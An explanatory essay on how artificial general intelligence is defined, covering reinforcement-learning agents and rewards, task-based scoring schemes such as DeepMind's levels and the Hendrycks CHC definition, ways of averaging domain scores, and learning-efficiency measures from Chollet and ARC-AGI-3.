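# What artificial general intelligence means, and whether reward-maximising agents are a special case of it

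## General intelligence, agents and rewards: the basic ideas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad competence, which most definitions require to be at human level or above. Much of the theory of AI describes intelligent machines as agents that act to maximise the total of a numerical signal called the reward. This raises the questions of what a machine must do to count as generally intelligent, and whether reward-maximising agents are one kind of such machine or the only kind.

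Companies already make claims that depend on what AGI means. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was already here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then announced that it had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The choice of definition matters because, as Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, machines met some older definitions several years ago but still lack faculties that others treat as essential.

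### Where the name comes from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper was about the next arms race, and Gubrud worried about factories and armies that could run without people. In keeping with that worry, his definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared whether a system could replace a person in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, and did not require it to be conscious or resemble the brain.

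Few people noticed, and the term was invented again around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he asked friends to suggest a title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel had dropped the working title, "Real AI", as too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, he explained in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel dates the book's publication to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the popularising of the term to 2007.

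Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the older label "strong AI" for two reasons. Its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for a program that beats chess champions, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for John Searle's thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

Narrow AI, unlike AGI, is competent at only one task or a few closely related ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives three famous examples. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not answer a question in English. Watson, which beat the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could not drive a car, and AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, could not play chess.

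All three were at or above the best human level in their own domain, so a high level of skill does not make a system general. Nor does a system have to be highly skilled to be general. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but, in the view of Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, general. Many people now conflate skill with generality and use "AGI" to mean a machine far above human level.

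*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in the machine-learning literature, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its capacity to be trained for any task, its success on new data, and the variety of its goals. A program that has a thousand skills but cannot learn another is general in the first sense but not the second. Goertzel thought the word "general" problematic because every real system will have limits and handle some kinds of problem better than others, so he saw generality as a matter of degree.

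### Agents, environments and rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) is relevant to general intelligence because it precisely describes a machine pursuing a goal in an unknown environment. In 2016, Leike called it the best formal model available for strong AI, meaning machines that surpass human level. In this model, an agent chooses actions, and its environment returns an observation and a reward after each one. The environment is everything other than the agent. By one common convention, it includes even the agent's own body, because the agent is only the part that makes decisions.

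Take a cleaning robot that starts its shift in a hall with a small stain on the floor. It can mop where it stands, which ends the shift, or drive on, first to a corridor and then to a kitchen with a large spill. Driving uses battery, so the designers set the reward for each drive at −1. Mopping the stain earns 2 and mopping the spill earns 5. Suppose the robot drives twice and then mops.

| Step | Observation | Action | Reward | Discounted at 0.9 | Discounted at 0.5 |
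|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall, small stain | drive on | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | corridor, clean floor | drive on | −1 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 | kitchen, large spill | mop | 5 | 4.05 | 1.25 |
| Return | | | 3 | 2.15 | −0.25 |

The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Without a discount it is −1 − 1 + 5 = 3. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes:

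return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the robot had mopped the stain in the hall, its return would have been 2 under any discount, because that reward comes immediately. The trip to the kitchen is therefore clearly better with no discount, slightly better at γ = 0.9 and much worse at γ = 0.5. Only the discount differs between these cases, so choosing it means choosing part of the agent's goal. Discounting also keeps the sum of bounded rewards finite when the interaction never ends, whereas a plain sum can grow without limit.

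Usually the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, so it has to maximise the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. If the kitchen is dirty only four days in five, and mopping a clean floor earns nothing, the undiscounted trip has an expected return of −1 − 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 2, the same as the stain in the hall is worth.

The sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far is the history, and the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from the history is its policy. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, turns this into a formal definition. He calls an observation paired with a reward a percept. An agent is a function π that takes any history ending in a percept and returns an action. An environment is a function μ that takes any history ending in an action, or the empty history, and returns a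 percept. The two functions then feed each other without end:

p₀ = μ(⟨⟩), a₀ = π(p₀), p₁ = μ(p₀, a₀), a₁ = π(p₀, a₀, p₁), …

For the robot, p₀ consists of the hall with its stain and a first reward, which is meaningless because the robot has not done anything yet. Other authors vary the details, for instance by allowing either function to be random, and Alexander does not consider his particular choices important.

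Under this definition, any function of the right form is an agent, including one that keeps driving forever regardless of the rewards it receives. The formalism specifies where reward enters the interaction but does not require the agent to use it.

In another of Alexander's examples, the environment is a game of chess. The observations are positions on the board, and the reward is 0 until the game ends, when it is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A good agent gradually learns to play chess. The same agent should also be able to learn Go, because nothing about chess was built into it. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter based a measure of intelligence on this kind of generality, scoring an agent by its expected return in every computable environment.

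A utility function is a broader notion than return. It scores outcomes, or whole histories, by how much the agent prefers them. Return is one such function, since it is calculated by adding up the rewards in a history. But a utility function need not be a sum of step-by-step numbers, and the agent need not receive it as a signal. One could give the robot a function that assigns 1 to every history in which the kitchen ends up clean and the robot never enters the bedroom, and 0 to all others. A robot that planned by this function would have a goal but receive no reward. Leike allows for such cases when he describes acting as choosing in pursuit of some goal, which may be reward, understanding the environment, or something else. The argument that reward maximisers are a special case of general intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can have a goal without receiving reward.

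Most work on RL also makes the simplifying assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a Markov reward, which depends only on the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Given the current state and action, what happens next doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so a policy can choose actions from the current state alone. The robot's shift is an MDP as long as each observation shows where the robot is and what is dirty. A bonus for never passing through the corridor twice would not be a Markov reward unless the state included a record of past visits.

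Outside such examples, an agent's current observation rarely contains everything it needs to know. Leike illustrates this with a supermarket shopper, who has to remember what is missing at home because nothing visible in the shop shows it. Such an agent needs memory, and its observation alone is not a state.

### Three things called "reinforcement learning"

People use "reinforcement learning" to mean a problem, a family of algorithms or a type of agent. It is hard even to state the question of how reward maximisers relate to AGI without distinguishing these three meanings.

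The reinforcement learning (RL) problem is to obtain a high return in an environment that the agent does not know beforehand. Leike distinguishes it from planning, where the true environment is available from the start and the only difficulty is computation. An agent that has to learn must also explore. A robot that has never left the hall cannot know about the kitchen, and each time it goes to find out, it gives up reward that it could have had for certain. Anything able to act can face this problem. Alexander imagines a tournament in which human competitors see observations and rewards on a screen and play environments that the hosts have picked in secret. The competitors face the RL problem even though nobody has programmed them with an RL algorithm.

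Q-learning is one of the oldest algorithms for solving the reinforcement learning problem. It estimates the return to expect from each action in each state and corrects the estimates as rewards come in. Deep Q-networks (DQN) store these estimates in a neural network instead of a table. DeepMind trained DQN on Atari video games, using the change in score as the reward, and according to Leike it reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get past several obstacles to a key before receiving any reward. DQN explored by making some of its moves at random and practically never reached the key.

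A reward-maximising agent is one that chooses its actions because it expects them to bring the most reward, regardless of how it came to choose that way. For example, if designers gave a cleaning robot a full map of the house and a list of the rewards, it could calculate the best route. It would then be a reward maximiser without ever having learned anything by trial and error.

Whether training with an RL algorithm produces a reward maximiser is a separate question. Alexander notes in a footnote that developers often train an agent on a supercomputer and then publish only the resulting model, a neural network with its weights. The published model responds to observations, but it has no mechanism for learning from rewards and cannot take them as input. Engineers still say that "an RL agent" controls a camera, when the controller is a model obtained by training an RL agent. Alexander thinks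 this loose usage causes no confusion in practice. That may be true in engineering, but the conclusion of an argument about what advanced AI systems will want can depend entirely on treating "trained with reward" as if it meant "seeks reward".

Even when it no longer receives rewards, a published Q-network still estimates the future return of every available action, and the software around it picks the action with the highest estimate. Its choices therefore still depend on expected reward, as the network learned to estimate it. Another network trained with reinforcement learning might map observations straight to actions without estimating return. Once neither network receives rewards, one can tell them apart only by looking at how each selects its actions.

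### Language models

Language models acquire their abilities in two stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word across very large amounts of existing text, without any reward. They then have the model produce its own attempts, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a reward, and this stage is RL in the sense of an algorithm. Brockman, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, says that better pretraining speeds up the later process of trying out ideas and learning from mistakes, because the model has fewer mistakes to make.

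The agent-environment loop fits a language model fairly easily, with the text so far as the history and the next word as the action. It is less clear that reward explains the model's breadth. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text is a special task because doing it well takes grammar and much knowledge of the world, and that once a system has mastered language, it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. If he is right that the first large language models were already general, their generality came from learning to predict text, before anyone trained them with rewards.

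## AGI as human-level performance across many tasks

The most common definition of AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, trace this definition to Legg and Goertzel and point out that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. It also leaves open how well the machine must do each task, and what to conclude if it does some very well and others not at all.

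Proposals differ widely in which tasks they include and how well a machine must perform them. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Few adults can do the last of these, though most can understand a film. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but they doubt that passing all five would show that it is. A far stricter definition that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collected requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

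### Jobs and economic value

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do. Nilsson adds, in a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, that we could measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines can do.

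The sample jobs for the employment test in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a program without a body could not pass. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as more demanding than two others that need a robot: walking into an unfamiliar house and making coffee, and Goertzel's test of enrolling at a university and earning a degree.

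The fraction of human work that machines can do depends on how one counts it. If every occupation counts once, roofer's helper counts as much as programmer. Weighting occupations by their number of workers or their wages would give a different figure for the same machines.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is harder to meet than Nilsson's test because the system must outperform people rather than just do their jobs, but easier because "most" of the work is enough. Morris and colleagues like that the definition does not depend on how the system works inside and that economic value offers a measure of performance. They object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, have no clear price, although they may show up indirectly in book sales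 or a chief executive's success.

Their other objection is that a system able to do a job might produce no economic value, because the law or public opinion could keep it out of the workplace. The Charter's wording does not strictly require deployment, but any attempt to measure AGI by revenue would. "Most" is also difficult to apply, because the price of a kind of work tends to fall when machines take it over, so the list of economically valuable work changes as the machines improve. The Charter also does not mention physical work. Morris and colleagues guess that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

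Some definitions use money alone. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million in a few months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, equated true AGI with 10% economic growth. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. This seems to rule out profit as a definition, but not Nilsson's test, which an iPhone could not pass.

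### DeepMind's levels and its 2026 framework

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. Under these principles, a definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. A system should qualify if it is able to do the tasks, even if it hasn't been deployed. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life. The definition should also mark stages on a path instead of a single endpoint.

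Because of the first principle, an AGI need not be conscious or think like a human. By the same reasoning it does not matter whether the system chooses its actions to maximise reward. A reward maximiser and a pretrained text predictor with the same results would get the same rating. The metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and Morris and colleagues treat these as prerequisites for generality. (Other researchers make the learning of new skills the whole definition.)

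The result is a grid with two columns, narrow and general, and six levels of performance. The ratings below are out of date because they describe the language models of 2023.

| Level | Threshold | General systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where humans do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
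| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | none |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | none |

Narrow systems had reached much higher levels than general ones. The spelling checker Grammarly was at Level 3 and AlphaGo was at Level 4, which Morris and colleagues renamed "Exceptional" in 2025.

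From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. For example, they would compare its English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard higher than it sounds. If one adult in a hundred can program, the median programmer is better at programming than about 99.5% of all adults. A Competent AGI would have to match the median practitioner in most cognitive skills at once, which no single person does.

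The standard is loose about how many tasks a system must do well. A system's level is the minimum it reaches on "most" tasks. In September 2023 the best language models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Level 1 overall. They gave no number for "most". On a list of 100 tasks, a system could qualify for a level by reaching it on 51 and failing the other 49 completely, as long as the failures did not include the metacognitive prerequisites. No such list exists, and Morris and colleagues concede that unambiguous ratings would require a standard set of tasks.

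People can agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because their definitions fall at different levels of the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig held that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, which corresponds to Level 1. Legg's definition fits Level 2 best, and Morris and colleagues put the Charter's definition, which is based on replacing labour, at Level 4.

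The grid has only two columns, narrow and general, so generality is all or nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposes five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the grid but adds a "broad" column between narrow and general.

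In March 2026, a DeepMind team that again included Morris and Legg turned to the missing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (of text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

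In this scheme, reinforcement learning is one of six kinds of learning. It is the ability to learn from the rewards and punishments that follow an action. A general system should have this ability, but having it does not make reward the system's goal. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendencies, including its willingness to take risks and how well its values match ours, as a separate subject that needs its own tests.

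In their procedure, a system takes a broad set of private tests for each faculty, and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tests under the same conditions. They then calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score.

A system above the median in all ten faculties, they write, can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together, because someone who loses to the system at reasoning may beat it at memory. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median in each would outperform only one person in 1,024 on all ten. Human abilities do correlate, so the true share would be larger, but still below half. The problem hardly matters for a system at the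 99th percentile in each faculty, since at most 1% of people could beat it on any given one, and it would therefore outperform at least 90% of them on all ten.

The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper are of hypothetical systems. They consider existing tests inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework on Google's blog in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a public competition to build the necessary evaluations.

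### A well-educated adult in ten domains

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the term AGI "not very useful" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They saw no clear finish line because different abilities arrive at different times. Seven months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and 31 co-authors set one in *A Definition of AGI*. By its definition, an AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill in them.

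To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. The theory comes from a century of factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many tests and look for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard list has 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones.

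This exclusion is a choice about which tasks count. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its domains from CHC theory, but it gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score. A system with perfect cognitive abilities and no body would score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but 50% on this one.

Each of their ten domains is worth 10 points, and 100 points mean AGI.

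| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
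| Long-term memory storage | recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost three of these points, two on induction and one on adaptation. The adaptation test is to sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on each attempt.

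The definition specifies tasks but not a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions. It also means that two graders may reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table doesn't show how the best models of 2026 perform.

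*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI against a list of criteria, rates this one highly for specifying its reference class precisely. But Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Until a sample of adults has taken the tests, nobody will know how far below 100% a typical well-educated adult would score.

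*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also finds the definition ambiguous, because it leaves out autonomous action without stating whether a system need only perform when prompted. If so, a system that answered every question but never did anything on its own initiative could score 100%, although it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which specifies "highly autonomous systems".

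### Combining the scores

Imagine a system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages:

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

The geometric mean multiplies the ten percentages and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

So the same system has an AGI score of 90% by the arithmetic mean and 0% by the geometric mean. Neither figure is a good description of a system that forgets every conversation but can reason, see and do mathematics as well as the standard requires. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive near zero. If the memory score rises from 0% to 1%, the arithmetic mean rises from 90% to 90.1% and the geometric mean from 0% to 63%.

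Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case and write that such a system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, a comparison that fits poorly with adding up points.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the objection general. The arithmetic mean assumes that strength in one domain can compensate for weakness in another, whereas he thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in all of them. He replaces it with a family of means, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores and a number p sets how much compensation to allow:

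Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Mₚ is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls without limit, Mₚ approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages Mₚ over all p from −1 to 1 rather than picking one value. A score of zero in any domain would make Mₚ zero for every p ≤ 0, so he replaces zeros with one millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

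The first row of the table below applies his formula to the imaginary system, and the other rows show his results. His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the 57% in *A Definition of AGI*.

| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine perfect domains, no memory storage | 90% | 81% | 25% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

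The 25% and 16% under p = 0 are above zero only because of the floor, since the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. With a floor of one trillionth, the 25% would drop to 6%. Fourati interprets the floor as the least competence a test could detect, but one millionth is a convenient value rather than a measured one.

As evidence that his measure is more realistic, he cites ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18%. Those scores are closer to his 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and a benchmark with easier puzzles would have produced scores closer to 58%.

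A strict rule also depends heavily on how abilities are divided. When Fourati takes the geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score there falls from 70% to 5% because of a zero on a card-sorting task worth one point out of 100. If abilities were divided finely enough, almost any person would have a zero somewhere. Small gains can also raise the score sharply. Fourati simulates a system identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is only 3 points higher, but by his formula the average over p more than doubles, to about 55%.

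The choice of mean doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under the definition. No domain score can exceed 100%, so each of these means equals 100% only when all ten scores do. The choice matters to someone who reads 57% as just over halfway to AGI, or who would accept 90% as AGI.

Setting a minimum for each domain avoids the choice. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) requires a system's worst result in each family of abilities to pass a threshold. Burnell and colleagues similarly treat a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness. A minimum makes it clear whether a system qualifies but shows little about its progress, since improving nine abilities doesn't change the result while a tenth stays below the minimum.

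### Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

Averaging works better for people than for machines because, as Fourati notes, people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. A person's average therefore rarely hides a score of zero. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for remembering yesterday's conversation, a profile that would suggest brain damage in a person.

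The same correlations make short tests informative about people, but they may not hold for machines. Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that human tests can mislead when given to machines because their designers meant them to distinguish between people or judge a person's fitness for something. An examiner who sees a person solve a calculus problem need not check whether that person can remember a shopping list. Hendrycks and colleagues cite findings that the capabilities of various AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in pretraining. This suggests that machine abilities also rise together to some extent, but it does not show that they divide into the same ten domains.

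They test the narrow abilities one by one, so that nobody has to infer one from another. They also advise evaluators to rephrase questions, in case the developer trained the model on the originals, and they treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient. These precautions deal with memorised answers and gaps between abilities, but they do not guarantee that a task calls on the same ability in a person and in a language model. A person who hears a list of nonsense words once must hold it in mind to put it in alphabetical order. A language model has the list in its context window, the text it can process at one time, which is more like having it on paper. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for this textual part of working memory.

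Burnell and colleagues are more cautious. They list construct validity, or whether a test isolates the faculty it is meant to measure, among the main sources of uncertainty in any profile. They recommend testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats, and they admit that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in any of the ten faculties affects practical work. Some machine abilities also have no exact human counterpart. A model takes in text directly, while a person must see or feel the letters, so Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a human who reads it.

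The sharpest disagreement is over whether to test models with tools. If a model looks up a historical date on the internet, the test no longer measures its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". In their view, external search masks a model's unreliable recall, while very long context windows mask its inability to store new memories and require an unmanageable amount of computation for work lasting days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose its parts and it may not be possible to separate them. They would give the human participants the same tools. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

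A model might write notes to a file and consult them the next day. If it reliably recalls what its user told it, Burnell and colleagues have good reason to credit it with memory, since they care how well a system keeps track of information, not how. Hendrycks and colleagues might still call the file a contortion and withhold some or all of the 10 points. That would be hard to reconcile with the principle that AGI depends on capabilities, not processes, unless the file fails at something an integrated memory can do, such as drawing on weeks of experience without searching for it.

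## AGI as the ability to learn new tasks

A score on a list of tasks does not show how a machine acquired its skills. It may have learned a task from a few examples, or its developers may have trained it on millions. Some researchers therefore define AGI as a machine that can learn new skills as efficiently as people can.

The main objection to task lists is that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by giving it unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of how well machines learn, argues that this masks how well the system generalises. Deep Blue won at chess because its engineers had given it ways of judging positions and a very fast search, so its victory was much stronger evidence of their intelligence than of its own.

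In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) argued that any standard set of tests, however long, would be beaten by systems specialised for it, which they called "the very antithesis of AGI". A general system has to handle tasks that its designers could not foresee. But we can only call a task new if we know how much it differs from the tasks the system has already encountered, and Thórisson and colleagues complained that AI had no theory for comparing tasks.

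### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. His measure takes account of the system's priors, which are what it knows before it starts on a task, and its experience, which is the information it receives while learning. It also includes generalisation difficulty, or how far the final test goes beyond the training. In simplified notation:

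I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]

Here w is the value the evaluator places on a task, and θ is the level of skill the system must reach. C is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula. G is the generalisation difficulty, P the priors and E the experience.

Chollet expresses G, P and E as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. G is the fraction that remains to be written given the best solution to the training examples, so it is 0 if the test repeats the training. P is the fraction that the system's starting state supplies. E is the sum of the relevant new information in each training step. It can exceed 1 because information that the system fails to learn counts again when it is repeated.

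Three hypothetical programs learn a card game until each wins 80% of its matches, so θ = 0.8. Each program has a single curriculum, with w = 1 and G = 0.5. These values and those of P and E below are invented.

| Program | P | E | θ × G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the rules, plays 50 games | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Knows only the rules, plays 5,000 games | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Has a built-in strategy guide, plays 50 games | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

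All three programs would get the same score on a task list. By Chollet's measure, the program that needed 50 games scores eight times as high as the one that needed 5,000 and twice as high as the one that started with a strategy guide.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program for a task. Chollet's measure changes what the evaluator records about each task, but the evaluator still has to choose the tasks and their weights. A program that learned card games quickly but could learn nothing else would score well if the tasks were all card games and badly if they covered everything people do.

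Another objection to *On the Measure of Intelligence* is that learning efficiency is only part of intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. An elderly mathematician may learn new software slowly and still prove theorems that nobody else can. Most people would call her intelligent because of what she can do now.

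Pei Wang, another AI researcher, also defines intelligence by adaptation. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he describes it as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This excludes a program that already contains the right answer to everything it will be asked, and an imaginary machine with unlimited time to compute. Chollet's formula, by contrast, lowers a learner's score for using more information but not for using more computation. Two programs that each played ten games would score the same even if one then calculated for a year and the other for an hour, although only the second could keep up with an environment that changes every day.

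In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo applies the distinction between skill and learning to the ways developers might build AGI. He contrasts a task-based approach, in which developers train systems specifically for each of many tasks, with a generalisation-based approach, in which a system takes on new tasks with little or no training on them. The task-based approach can work well where there is plenty of data. It is much less promising for a job such as running a company, because nobody can train a system on thousands of complete careers as a chief executive. A system that does such a job well will probably have to apply what it learned from other tasks.

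### ARC-AGI-3

A practical test can approximate Chollet's measure by setting tasks that require little prior knowledge and measuring how much experience a system needs to master them. ARC Prize has built a series of benchmarks on this principle. The first two used static puzzles that required the system to infer a pattern from examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses interactive games instead. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation said it hoped to use the new benchmark to make the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and machines learn.

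According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for evaluations, and 55 private ones for a competition. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid, and its later levels recombine the mechanics of earlier ones. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what the goal is. The player has to experiment, build a model of how the game works, guess which state counts as winning, and plan how to reach it. Rewards are sparse, so a system that waited for them before choosing a goal would make little progress.

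The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists several resources that a learner can use up, including data, time, computation and risk, and then reduces them all to one number: how many actions the player takes. For each level, the score is

(human actions / system's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. The square punishes systems that stumble on the solution by trying everything. Thinking is free, however, so the benchmark ignores the limit on computation that Wang considers essential.

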